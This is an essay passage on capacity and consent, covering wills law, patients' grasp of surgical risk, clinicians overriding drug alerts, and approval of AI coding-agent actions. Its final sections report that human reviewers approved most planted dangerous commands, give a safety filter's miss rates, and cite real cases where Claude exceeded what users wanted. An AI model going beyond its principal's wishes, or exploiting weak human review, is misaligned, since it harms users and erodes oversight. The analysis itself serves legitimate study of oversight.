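If Dennis makes his will before the wedding, a careful solicitor would first ask a doctor to examine him. English lawyers call this the golden rule, which goes back to a 1975 judgment by Mr Justice Templeman. Under this rule, when an elderly or seriously ill person makes a will, a doctor should confirm that the person has capacity and record the examination.

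The rule calls for better evidence of Dennis's ability but leaves the required level of ability unchanged, which is roughly what Pugh recommends for risky treatment. Dennis must meet the same four parts of the *Banks* test whether or not a doctor sees him. Judges have upheld wills made without a doctor, and a doctor's approval does not guarantee that a will is valid.

Unlike Pugh's proposal, the golden rule applies when capacity is more likely to be in doubt, whatever the stakes. A healthy 30-year-old can leave ten million pounds without seeing a doctor, but Dennis should see one even if he is leaving only a modest house.

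Another reason to gather the evidence early is that a judge normally considers a will only after the person who made it has died, perhaps decades later, when it is too late to examine them. Doctors who doubt a patient's refusal, by contrast, can talk to her again. In 2012 Mr Justice Hedley found that an elderly man with dementia who wanted to remarry was able to marry but not to manage his property, and that he could still make a will at times. The judge warned that any will made without medical evidence from the same time would be open to serious challenge. Such challenges are becoming more common. A 2026 feature in the Law Gazette reports 11,362 applications to block probate, the official approval of a will, in 2024, 56% more than in 2019.

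Solicitors Journal's *Modernising the law of wills* calls the golden rule "much-criticised". The rule identifies which clients solicitors should take care with but gives little help with assessing them. An old man who feels well may also resent being sent to a doctor before he can leave his money to his children.

### One test for wills?

English law currently has two tests for the capacity to make a will. Judges apply *Banks* when assessing a will after the person has died, while the Court of Protection applies the Mental Capacity Act when deciding whether to make a will for a living person. In May 2025 the Law Commission recommended using the Act's test for both. It found no logical reason for the difference, which is an accident of history.

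It expected the new standard to be "just slightly different", not higher or lower. The Act might exclude some people who pass *Banks*, such as those who cannot understand the indirect consequences of their wills. It might also admit people whom *Banks* excludes because illness has changed their feelings and values. Suppose Alzheimer's disease made Dennis cold towards his daughter but left his understanding intact. Under *Banks*, a will that cut her out could fail because the illness had poisoned his affections. Under the Act it might stand, unless a judge decided that he could not really "use or weigh" her claim. Assessors would then have to decide when a change in someone's values is part of an illness, a difficulty that also arose with anorexia.

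To limit such changes, the Law Commission wants the Act's official guidance to explain the parts of the *Banks* test. It would also replace the golden rule with a detailed code of practice, which anyone who prepares wills professionally would have to take into account. The law would presume that the person had capacity, though the Law Commission doubts that this would alter many disputed cases, because challengers must already raise doubt about a will that looks rational and has been properly signed. It also recommends that marriage should no longer cancel an earlier will, which would protect Dennis's children without making it harder for him to marry.

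The government has not yet decided whether to accept any of these reforms. It first said, in May 2025, that they "deserve detailed consideration", and that September a minister promised next steps "in the near future" (Parallel Parliament, *Wills*, 2025). In June 2026 the justice minister Sarah Sackman told the House of Commons that the government would respond "in due course" (Hansard, *Modernising Wills*, 2026). *Peers pressure government over electronic wills inaction* (Rose, 2026) reports that a House of Lords committee then wrote to her that "the course is now due".

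Rose (2026), in *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills*, published on 25 November, reports that Sackman replied that officials were working on the recommendations and that a formal response would come "as soon as possible". For now, a judge would still assess Dennis's will by the *Banks* test, and his wedding would cancel it.

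## Surgical risk: grasping the gist and recalling the details

Judges kept the test for marriage simple by leaving out most of the facts. Surgeons can't leave out as much, because they have to warn patients about the risks that matter, often as numbers. Patients quickly forget these numbers or misremember them. If a patient agrees to an operation and a month later gives the wrong figure for its risk, it isn't obvious whether she understood what she was agreeing to.

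### Exact words and bottom lines

The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed fuzzy-trace theory to explain how people remember information and use it to make decisions. Suppose a patient hears that an operation carries a 2% risk of stroke. According to the theory, she stores a *verbatim* memory of the exact words and number, and a separate *gist* memory of what they mean to her, such as "it's fairly safe, but it could give me a stroke". The gist usually lasts longer, so she may forget the number and still know what it meant.

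A person can form several gists of the same fact, some cruder than others. According to the theory, adults usually decide on the simplest gist that lets them choose, even with the exact figures in front of them. Experts rely on gist more than novices do, so Reyna does not regard this as a shortcut for people who are bad at arithmetic. In one experiment with official safety information about medicines, older patients who knew the drugs remembered the exact text less well than young adults did but were better at telling true statements from false ones.

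People also have to interpret a number before they can use it. A drug that reduces pain by 30% might take a patient's pain from 7 out of 10 to about 5. If she can't bear a 7 but can live with a 5, the drug could change her life. If she was already coping with the 7, she may not think the drug is worth the side effects.

### Waiting for carotid surgery

In a carotid endarterectomy, a surgeon opens an artery in the neck and removes the fatty material narrowing it. The operation lowers the risk of a later stroke but can also cause one. In *The Role of Risk and Benefit Perception in Informed Consent for Surgery*, Lloyd, Hayes and colleagues (2001) surveyed 71 patients on the waiting list a month after their first consultation, and questioned some of them again the day before surgery.

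The local risk of a stroke from the operation was 2%, but patients' estimates ranged from 0% to 65%. Their estimates of the risk without surgery also differed significantly from what the surgeon had told them, and they expected more benefit from the operation than it could provide. Lloyd and colleagues concluded that most of the patients did not understand the risks and benefits. Their understanding had not improved by the day before surgery, when they thought the operation both more dangerous and more beneficial than they had at first.

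Some patients were still on the waiting list even though they thought the operation was more likely to cause a stroke than to prevent one. By their own figures, they should have refused it. One explanation, from fuzzy-trace theory, is that they had never used the figures. They may have decided on something like "my artery could give me a stroke and the surgeon can clear it", and given a percentage only because a researcher asked for one. But Lloyd and colleagues also reported that some patients' answers seemed to contradict the theory, so the survey does not clearly support it.

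### Is 0% a better answer than 10%?

The standard example in this debate is a patient who consents to carotid surgery with a 2% risk of life-threatening complications. *Effective Ways to Communicate Risk and Benefit* (Wilhelms and Reyna, 2013) describes the case, citing *The Importance of Memory in Informed Consent for Surgical Risk* (Reyna and Hamilton, 2001). If the patient later recalls the risk as 0%, he is wrong by two percentage points, and if he recalls it as 10%, he is wrong by eight. A test of exact memory would therefore favour the first answer. But a patient who says 10% at least knows that he is taking a risk, while one who says 0% thinks the operation can't harm him, and Wilhelms and Reyna conclude that he can't give truly informed consent.

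This is a good argument against grading patients by the numbers they remember. But a number that is too high can also do harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that clearing the artery would lower a patient's chance of a later stroke by six percentage points, not counting any stroke the surgery might cause.

| Risk of surgery, as the patient sees it | Overall effect on his chance of a stroke | Choice if he goes by the numbers |
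|---|---|---|
| 2% (the true figure) | 4 points lower | Accept |
| 0% | 6 points lower | Accept |
| 10% | 4 points higher | Refuse |

Here the patient who says 0% makes the same choice as a well-informed patient, while the one who says 10% turns down an operation that would probably help him. Someone who says 65% also knows surgery can cause a stroke, but nobody would say he understands his situation.

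Understanding matters because it helps a patient choose the option that suits him and because it makes the risk one that he has agreed to take. The patient who says the risk is 0% may choose well by luck, even without understanding the risk. But if he wakes up unable to speak, he can fairly say that he never agreed to take that chance.

Supporters of the gist standard can account for the man who says 65% by requiring a slightly more precise gist. A patient should know that the operation could cause a stroke and also that it is safer than leaving the artery alone. The surgeon has to ask him to compare the options, because the man who says 65% will pass if she asks only whether the operation is risky.

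### How much people understand

*Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies published up to October 2013. It excluded studies of patients with cognitive deficits, so widespread incapacity is unlikely to explain the results.

| What participants had to understand | Share who did |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
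| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The possible benefits | 74.0% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% |
| Other treatment was available if they left | 64.1% |
| The study was comparing treatments | 62.9% |
| Placebo | 53.3% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% |

Only 54.9% could name at least one risk. Tam and colleagues found no sign that understanding had improved over 30 years.

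If valid consent required a volunteer to understand the risks, the placebo and the randomisation, then judging by these averages, at most about half of volunteers would qualify. Fewer than one in five would qualify if understanding one of the three made a person no more likely to understand the others. The true share is probably in between.

A more recent review, *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), covered only 14 studies but found a similar pattern. Most participants knew that they could refuse or withdraw, while far fewer understood placebos, randomisation or risks. The share who understood randomisation ranged from 10% to 96% across studies. People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In an Argentine study, 51% of participants rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% did well when tested.

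Surgical patients also tend to know more about what doctors will do than about what could go wrong. *Effect of informed consent on patients undergoing gastrointestinal surgery* reports that of 414 patients, 94% could fully recall their diagnosis and 82% the operation, but only 56% the possible complications. In 2025 researchers questioned 80 men who had considered joining a trial that compared surgery with radiotherapy for prostate cancer. According to *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not*, over 80% knew the trial was comparing two treatments, but fewer than half answered correctly about its risks.

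Most of these figures depend on memory, as the MacCAT-T's understanding scores partly do. In 13 of the 14 studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, participants had to answer without looking at the consent form, in one case up to five years after signing it. In the remaining study, participants could consult the form, and everyone in one group knew the risks. *Patient and Proxy Recall After Providing Written or Oral Informed Consent* describes a trial in Geneva whose patients had a median age of 83. Staff spent an average of 24 minutes explaining the study, yet a month later 32% of the patients or relatives they asked did not know that the patient was in it. Some of them had probably understood the explanation and then forgotten it.

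But forgetting may not explain why some volunteers don't know that chance will decide their treatment. That is a central fact about the trial, and fuzzy-trace theory predicts that people remember such facts better than numbers. The theory is more helpful for understanding volunteers who talk about how the trial might benefit them. Some of them may know that a benefit is unlikely and hope for one anyway, though researchers often conclude that they have mistaken the trial for treatment.

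### Shorter and simpler forms

One obvious remedy is a shorter consent form. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (2026), researchers gave 334 people a long, medium or short version of a form and then asked them 14 questions.

| | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Thought the form too long | 40% | 12% | 16% |
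| Felt well informed | 93% | 96% | 96% |

The medium form did best, and the short one was not significantly better than the long one. This may be because people need some background to see what a fact means. Wilhelms and Reyna advise doctors to give reasons along with facts, and a very short form has little room for reasons. The last row is more worrying, because nearly everyone felt well informed, including people who had read the long form and got about a third of the answers wrong. A doctor therefore learns very little by asking "Do you feel you understand?"

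Hospitals have also tried replacing their general consent forms with forms written for one procedure. *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice*, a review of these attempts, found mixed results. When one British hospital added a specific form for knee surgery, patients' understanding rose from 57% to 81%. In a randomised trial of 100 men having prostate surgery, a specific form helped patients estimate the chance of needing another operation, but not the chance that their symptoms would improve.

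Dababneh, Hebert and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, name complicated medical language, lack of time and differences in literacy as common obstacles to understanding. Language models can help with the language. In 2024 Rohaid Ali and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to simplify surgical consent forms from 15 academic medical centres. The average reading level fell from that of a first-year college student to that of a 13-year-old, and medical and legal reviewers judged the simplified forms adequate. These results don't show that patients understood the operations better, however. In the 2026 experiment, the shortest form was not the one that people understood best.

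### What must a patient understand?

The philosophers Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp gave an influential answer in their 1986 book *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*. They treat consent as an autonomous authorisation. The patient must intend to authorise the operation, nobody else may control her decision, and she must have substantial, though not complete, understanding. She has to grasp that she is giving permission, as well as the facts that matter to her decision, including its likely consequences. On this view, a man who thinks that carotid surgery carries no risk has not validly consented if the risk of a stroke would have mattered to him.

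Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich require much less. They argue that philosophers have wrongly assumed that a patient must understand everything a doctor must disclose. A doctor has to disclose the risks because hiding them would be a way of controlling the patient's choice. But the patient needs to understand only that someone is asking for her consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she would be permitting. If the surgeon explained the 2% risk clearly and the man still thought it was zero, his consent could be valid.

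English law also separates disclosure from the validity of consent, though in a different way. Mulheron (2026), in *Ten years on*, explains that a patient can sue for negligence if her doctor failed to warn her of an important risk, but that her consent still prevents a claim for battery, the wrong of touching someone without permission. Millum and Bromwich are stricter here, because they think a failure to disclose can invalidate consent.

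Each theory has an awkward consequence. If Faden and Beauchamp are right, a large share of the volunteers in Tam and colleagues' review probably didn't give valid consent, although most of them were presumably ordinary adults with capacity. That makes it harder to maintain that most people can make most of their own decisions. Millum and Bromwich's view avoids this problem but gives little protection to the man who says 0%. If his surgeon notices the mistake, she surely ought to correct it before she operates, even if his consent is already valid.

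A gist standard falls between the two. The man would have to know the main ways surgery could harm him and roughly how it compares with doing nothing, but he wouldn't have to remember any figures. This seems about right for surgery. Most adults could meet the standard with a decent explanation, and a patient who met it would know what risk he was taking.

### Who chooses the gist?

The gist standard's main weakness is that patients seldom work out the gist by themselves. Wilhelms and Reyna advise doctors to identify the "bottom line" before speaking to the patient. Doctors can then steer the decision without saying anything false.

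Suppose a 50-year-old woman has an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery in her brain. One surgeon tells her that repairing it carries a 15% risk of lasting damage, while the aneurysm has only a 1% chance of bursting this year. Another tells her that 85 patients in 100 come through the operation without lasting damage, while the aneurysm has about a one in four chance of bursting over the next thirty years. Both are right, since a 1% risk every year adds up to about 26% over thirty years (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26). She would probably refuse surgery after hearing the first summary and accept it after hearing the second, and she would pass a test of understanding based on either one.

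Doctors can also get the gist wrong by accident. Wilhelms and Reyna describe an experiment in which physicians considered a disease that affects 10% of people and a test that is right 80% of the time, whether or not a person has the disease. The researchers asked whether a patient who tests positive has closer to a 30% or a 70% chance of having the disease. Out of 100 people, eight of the ten with the disease would test positive, and so would 18 of the 90 without it. The chance is therefore 8 in 26, or about 31%. Only 31% of the physicians chose 30%, fewer than the half expected from random guessing. A doctor who made this mistake would wrongly tell a patient who tested positive that she probably had the disease.

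The law gives patients only partial protection. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered an obstetrician who had not warned a small, diabetic woman about the risks of a vaginal birth. Mulheron reports a 9 to 10% chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck and at most about a 0.2% chance of permanent injury to the baby. The obstetrician feared that most women who heard this would ask for a caesarean. The court ruled that the obstetrician should have disclosed the risks because a reasonable patient would have thought them significant. But Mulheron adds that the choice between a percentage and a word like "uncommon" is still a matter of clinical judgment. Judges will generally accept that choice if a responsible body of doctors would support it, so a doctor can disclose every risk the law requires and still make one sound trivial.

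Reyna and her colleagues reply that giving patients all the facts neutrally isn't a real alternative. Edelson and Reyna (2023), in *Providing the Gist of Medical Expertise in the Context of Laws*, describe a nine-page guide for parents deciding about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. It lists among the disadvantages a one-in-a-million chance of a serious complication and the guilt a parent might feel if it happened. Edelson and Reyna argue that the list seems balanced but misleads parents, because the diseases are far more dangerous than the vaccine. More numbers may not help either. RT Magazine's *Too much information not always helpful in patient decision making* describes a bioethics journal article which argued that figures about risk can even lead patients to decide irrationally.

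Edelson and Reyna are right that no presentation is neutral, but the vaccine is an easy case because the evidence is one-sided. The woman with the aneurysm has to weigh possible damage now against possible damage decades later, and "surgery is safer in the long run" already favours surgery. For closer decisions like hers, they think the gist should be that there are reasonable options on both sides. They leave the question of how to choose the best gist to future research, but suggest drawing it from patients who have experience of the decision as well as from doctors. That would help, as long as some of those patients had turned the treatment down.

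It also helps to keep the number next to the label. *The effect of a supplementary (‘gist-based’) information leaflet on colorectal cancer knowledge* describes a bowel cancer screening leaflet that used phrases such as "most people [98 out of 100]". "Most people" would also be true of 55 out of 100, so readers need the number to judge whether the phrase is fair. Few may check it, however. *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* cites research in which emphasising the gist increased people's confidence and trust as well as their understanding. A slanted summary might also increase their trust, whether it came from a surgeon or from an AI agent describing its own plan.

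A patient can't easily detect a slanted summary, because she would need to know what it left out, but another doctor could. Before a risky operation, a hospital could ask a colleague who leans towards the other option to read the summary and add anything he thinks is missing. For the woman with the aneurysm, a colleague who favoured surgery would add the thirty-year figure to the first surgeon's summary. One who opposed surgery would make sure the second surgeon told her that 15 patients in 100 suffer lasting damage.

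## Prescribing alerts and permission prompts: approval under volume and time pressure

A patient deciding about carotid surgery usually has weeks to think about one question. A doctor may face thousands of computer warnings a year, and a programmer working with an AI agent may have to approve hundreds of its actions in a day. The doctor and the programmer clearly have the four abilities, but they can still lack situational capacity, because an able person who has to answer too many questions too quickly may not judge any of them properly.

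### Warnings that doctors override

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software checks the order against the patient's record. It warns the doctor if, for example, the drug interacts with another the patient takes, the record lists an allergy to it, or the dose is too high for the patient's kidneys. The doctor can change the order or override the warning, often by picking a reason from a list.

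*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of warnings. The doctors' most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. In many of the studies, pharmacists or other doctors later checked the records and judged whether the overrides were appropriate.

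| Type of warning | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

More recent reviews of drug-interaction warnings also found high override rates. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, put the average at about 80%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) put it at 90%, even after hospitals had adjusted their software to produce far fewer warnings. In the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues examined, the share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate ranged from 3% to over 90%. Only five of the 44 studies measured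 what happened to patients.

Doctors often have good reason to override warnings, because most don't matter. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one warning in 11 justified action before the patient's next regular visit. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a teaching hospital whose software produced 38,409 "very severe" warnings in three years. Doctors overrode 88% of them, yet pharmacists recommended a change for only 3% of the overrides they reviewed. One combination of two blood thinners accounted for half of the warnings.

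But doctors can respond correctly to most warnings and still mishandle many of the important ones. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that 7.3% of warnings were clinically appropriate and that doctors responded wrongly to 6% of all warnings. Almost two-thirds of those wrong responses, or about 4% of all warnings, were to appropriate warnings. Doctors therefore mishandled roughly half of the appropriate warnings.

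The usual explanation is *alert fatigue*, in which excessive or irrelevant warnings lead people to ignore even important ones. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews had a working definition of it. They point out that a high override rate doesn't establish alert fatigue. If doctors had stopped paying attention, they should override every type of warning at a similar rate, but in one study the rates differed by type. They recommend looking for a sustained fall in *appropriate* responses from an earlier baseline.

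### Repetition, workload and habit

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York to test two explanations for alert fatigue. Clinicians may have too much to process to pick out the warnings that matter (overload), or they may respond less to a signal as they get used to it (habituation).

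Over three and a half years, the clinicians received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug warnings. They typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings, so the results for reminders are more informative. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders they had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients they saw made no difference.

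To test habituation, Ancker and colleagues tracked the response to six new reminders month by month. The response peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, possibly because patients who came in late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. This is some evidence that clinicians don't become less responsive to a particular reminder over time. It is much weaker evidence against habituation in general, because the clinicians were already dealing with thousands of pop-ups a year and may have got used to dismissing them before the new reminders appeared. In an earlier trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to a prompt about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

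Clinicians who overrode a drug warning once went on to override 99.9% of its repeats. They may have done so by reflex, or they may have settled the question the first time. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined a warning about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Doctors accepted only 40% of the warnings when the patient had taken such painkillers before, but the paper's figures imply that they accepted 96% when the patient hadn't. This suggests that the doctors were considering the patient's history rather than dismissing every warning out of habit.

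### Rejecting a claim in 1.2 seconds

Time pressure is easier to see at the American health insurer Cigna. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica reported that a Cigna algorithm flagged claims for tests or treatments that were not on an approved list for the patient's diagnosis. Former employees said that Cigna's doctors then signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one of the doctors said. According to internal documents, the doctors rejected over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

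At that speed, all 300,000 would have taken about 100 hours. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the two months. Five minutes on each would have taken her about 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work.

One of the rejected claims was for a $350 blood test for vitamin D. The test had shown that the patient, Nick van Terheyden, was deficient. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his records and decided that the test had been necessary.

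Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and that nobody is denied care, since the reviews happen after treatment. When two members sued in 2023, Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable", according to The Hospitalist. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that the chair of a congressional committee had written to the company about the high rate of successful appeals. But Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, and those with strong cases were probably the most likely to, so we can't infer from the appeals how many of the 300,000 rejections were wrong.

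If the former employees are right, even an hour per claim would not have been enough, because the doctors didn't have the patients' files in front of them. Other Cigna doctors, who decided whether to approve treatment in advance, were at least supposed to think about each case, but their target was about four minutes per case. In a later report reposted by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, a former colleague recalled them complaining that they couldn't do a good job in that time.

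Thirty experts who met in Spain in March 2026 applied a similar distinction to AI agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is not enough to put a person nominally "in the loop". The person also needs enough information to understand what is happening and the power to intervene. An agent may also act faster than the person can review its actions.

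### Does tiredness matter?

Habit, lack of time and the rarity of real danger can each lead an able person to approve a decision too quickly. Tiredness may too, and rest might restore a tired person's judgment. But rest would not help a doctor who has one second per claim, or one whose software is wrong ten times out of eleven.

*Decision fatigue* is the idea that making decisions tires people and makes their later decisions worse. The best-known evidence is a 2011 study of Israeli parole boards, which found that judges were much more likely to grant parole in the morning or after a food break. The proposed explanation was that tired judges chose the safer option of keeping people in prison. Critics argued that the study had probably overestimated the effect, and an unpublished follow-up found a weaker one. Researchers still cite the original study. For example, *Decision fatigue among military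 primary care physicians* presents it as a demonstration of decision fatigue, along with a finding that doctors prescribe more antibiotics as a shift goes on.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, object that such patterns can arise in other ways. Different kinds of case may come up at different times of day, and researchers who search enough data for signs of tiredness will probably find some. So Andersson's team fixed their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the data, which covered 231,076 calls to 174 nurses on a Swedish medical advice line. The nurses rated how urgently each caller needed to see someone in person.

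The best comparison came from the early afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for six and a half hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had just started and taken about four. The phone system assigned callers more or less at random, so both groups dealt with the same mix of patients. Decision fatigue should have made the tired nurses rely more on their own usual rating for a given complaint, or rate cases as more urgent to be safe. Andersson and colleagues also compared calls before and after breaks. Neither comparison supported decision fatigue, and in every main test the data were more than 22 times more likely if tiredness made no difference.

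In the raw data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to about 15% of callers at eight in the morning and 21% at midnight. People who ring at midnight may be sicker, or may have no clinic open to go to, so this difference alone doesn't show decision fatigue, although a researcher could easily have read it that way.

The main tests used only about 13,000 of the calls, though that was enough to detect an effect of the size Andersson and colleagues were looking for. They also measured how nurses rated callers, not whether the ratings were correct, and the nurses had software to guide them. By contrast, *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 studies, including one of 605,835 forecasts by financial analysts, who became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. The Swedish study is stronger evidence than most of these because the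 researchers could not choose their analysis after seeing the results. It makes tiredness a poor default explanation for bad decisions late in the day. It applies less to someone watching for a rare danger, because a nurse has to think about every caller, while a programmer can approve nearly every prompt without any harm.

### Permission prompts

An AI coding agent writes and runs software for a programmer, who is its principal. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for approval by default before every file change and every command it ran, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Most of these actions are harmless, but a few could delete a company's data or publish its secrets.

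Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. About half of command-line users had also written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

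Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users are clicking by reflex. It points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work, so they don't approve everything. But programmers may reject plans more often than commands for reasons other than safety, such as wanting a different design.

An approval rate can't show whether people are paying attention unless one also knows how many of the prompts were dangerous. Suppose a programmer sees 200 prompts a day, one of which is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 199, or 99.5%, and someone who never read any of them would approve 100%. Even when that number is known, a careful programmer and a careless one can have the same rate. If each rejects six prompts, both approve 97%, but one may have read everything and rejected the dangerous command along with five harmless ones that puzzled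 her. The other may have rejected six at random, which gives a 3% chance of stopping the dangerous one.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

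The decline looks like habituation, but tiredness could also produce it. So could differences between testers, if those who clicked fastest were also the most likely to reach 50 prompts before the dangerous one appeared. The early figure matters more, because about 83% of the dangerous commands got through even before testers had much time to get tired or used to the prompts. Some testers may have already had the habit of approving prompts, and some may not have understood what they were reading. They also had less reason to be careful than a programmer working on her own company's systems, so she may well catch more than the roughly 17% they caught. She would have to catch several times as many before the prompts gave much protection.

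### Two hundred prompts a day

A programmer can probably spare 33 minutes a day to answer 200 prompts, but that allows only about 10 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read a long command, let alone find out which files it would change. If a proper check takes two minutes, 200 of them would take six hours and 40 minutes, and she might as well do the work herself.

Suppose one prompt a day is dangerous and she catches 13.6% of these, as the testers did. She would then stop about one dangerous command every seven working days and approve the other six. If she caught only 5%, she would stop one every 20 working days. Careful reading would rarely seem worth the trouble, because 199 times out of 200 it would only confirm that the command was safe. Ancker and colleagues describe a related tendency called probability matching, in which people respond to an alarm about as often as it turns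 out to be real. If one warning in 11 matters and a doctor acts on one in 11 without telling them apart, the doctor will act on only about 9% of those that matter.

An automatic filter could let her spend the same 33 minutes on fewer prompts. Anthropic tested a two-stage filter on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real ones in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The fast first stage alone flagged 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Adding the slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The table applies those rates to the programmer's day.

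| | Prompts she sees | Time for each | Chance that she sees the dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 10 seconds | 100% |
| First stage only | About 18 | Nearly 2 minutes | 93% |
| Both stages | 1 or 2 | As long as she needs | 83% |

With the first stage alone, she can match the testers' results without a filter by recognising only about 15% of the dangerous commands she sees. She would probably do much better with two minutes for each prompt and one dangerous command among 18 prompts instead of 200. However, any dangerous command the filter misses will run without anyone looking at it, and Anthropic's 52 examples are too few to estimate the miss rates precisely.

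Whether to use one stage or both depends, like the threshold for capacity, on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a programmer is working on a copy of her own files, a missed error would do little harm, so using both stages seems sensible. If she is changing a hospital's live database, reducing the risk of a missed error is worth 18 interruptions a day.

### Fewer and better-sorted prompts

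Hospitals have tried to reduce alert fatigue by removing irrelevant warnings, with modest results. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of warnings before such a change and 86% after. Doctors may accept narrowly targeted warnings much more often. They accepted between 60% and 66% of the genetic warnings about painkillers each year from 2020 to 2024, with no sign of a steady decline.

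Another remedy is to sort warnings by severity, so that the dangerous ones stand out. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes how Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the hospital that sorted warnings by severity and 34% at the one that didn't. But a rate of exactly 100% suggests that the software may have blocked the orders that triggered these warnings. If so, the result shows that blocking dangerous orders works, not that sorting warnings makes doctors more attentive.

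Making warnings less intrusive may lead clinicians to ignore more of them. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians responded much more to reminders that interrupted them than to those that didn't. Prompts might get more answers if they came at a better time instead. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a hospital worker described opening a patient's chart with "a very specific goal" and dismissing a prompt about resuscitation because it wasn't a priority at that moment.

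Anthropic has replaced most prompts with the automatic filter, which it calls auto mode. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. When the filter blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. At one company that adopted auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block.

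In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, the filter stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped only six that it would have allowed. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The experiment is better evidence, because users in the real sessions chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

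These results show that the filter is better than hurried clicking, but not that it is better than careful review. Anthropic still advises users to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes a developer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but checks each step when Claude reviews other people's work for him. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, and it is similar to Pugh's proposal that doctors assess capacity more thoroughly when the stakes are higher.

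A programmer can also approve a whole plan before the agent starts and leave most of the commands to the filter. She can then spend her full half hour on one long question instead of 200 short ones, though this helps only if she can understand the plan.

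## People reviewing an AI agent's plan: experiments on understanding

A programmer who approves a whole plan has time to read it, but she may still not understand what the agent is going to do. Since 2025, researchers have run several controlled experiments on what people understand when an agent shows them its work. The participants usually had only a few decisions to make, so fatigue and the number of prompts explain little of what they missed.

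### A permitted step that completes a forbidden sequence

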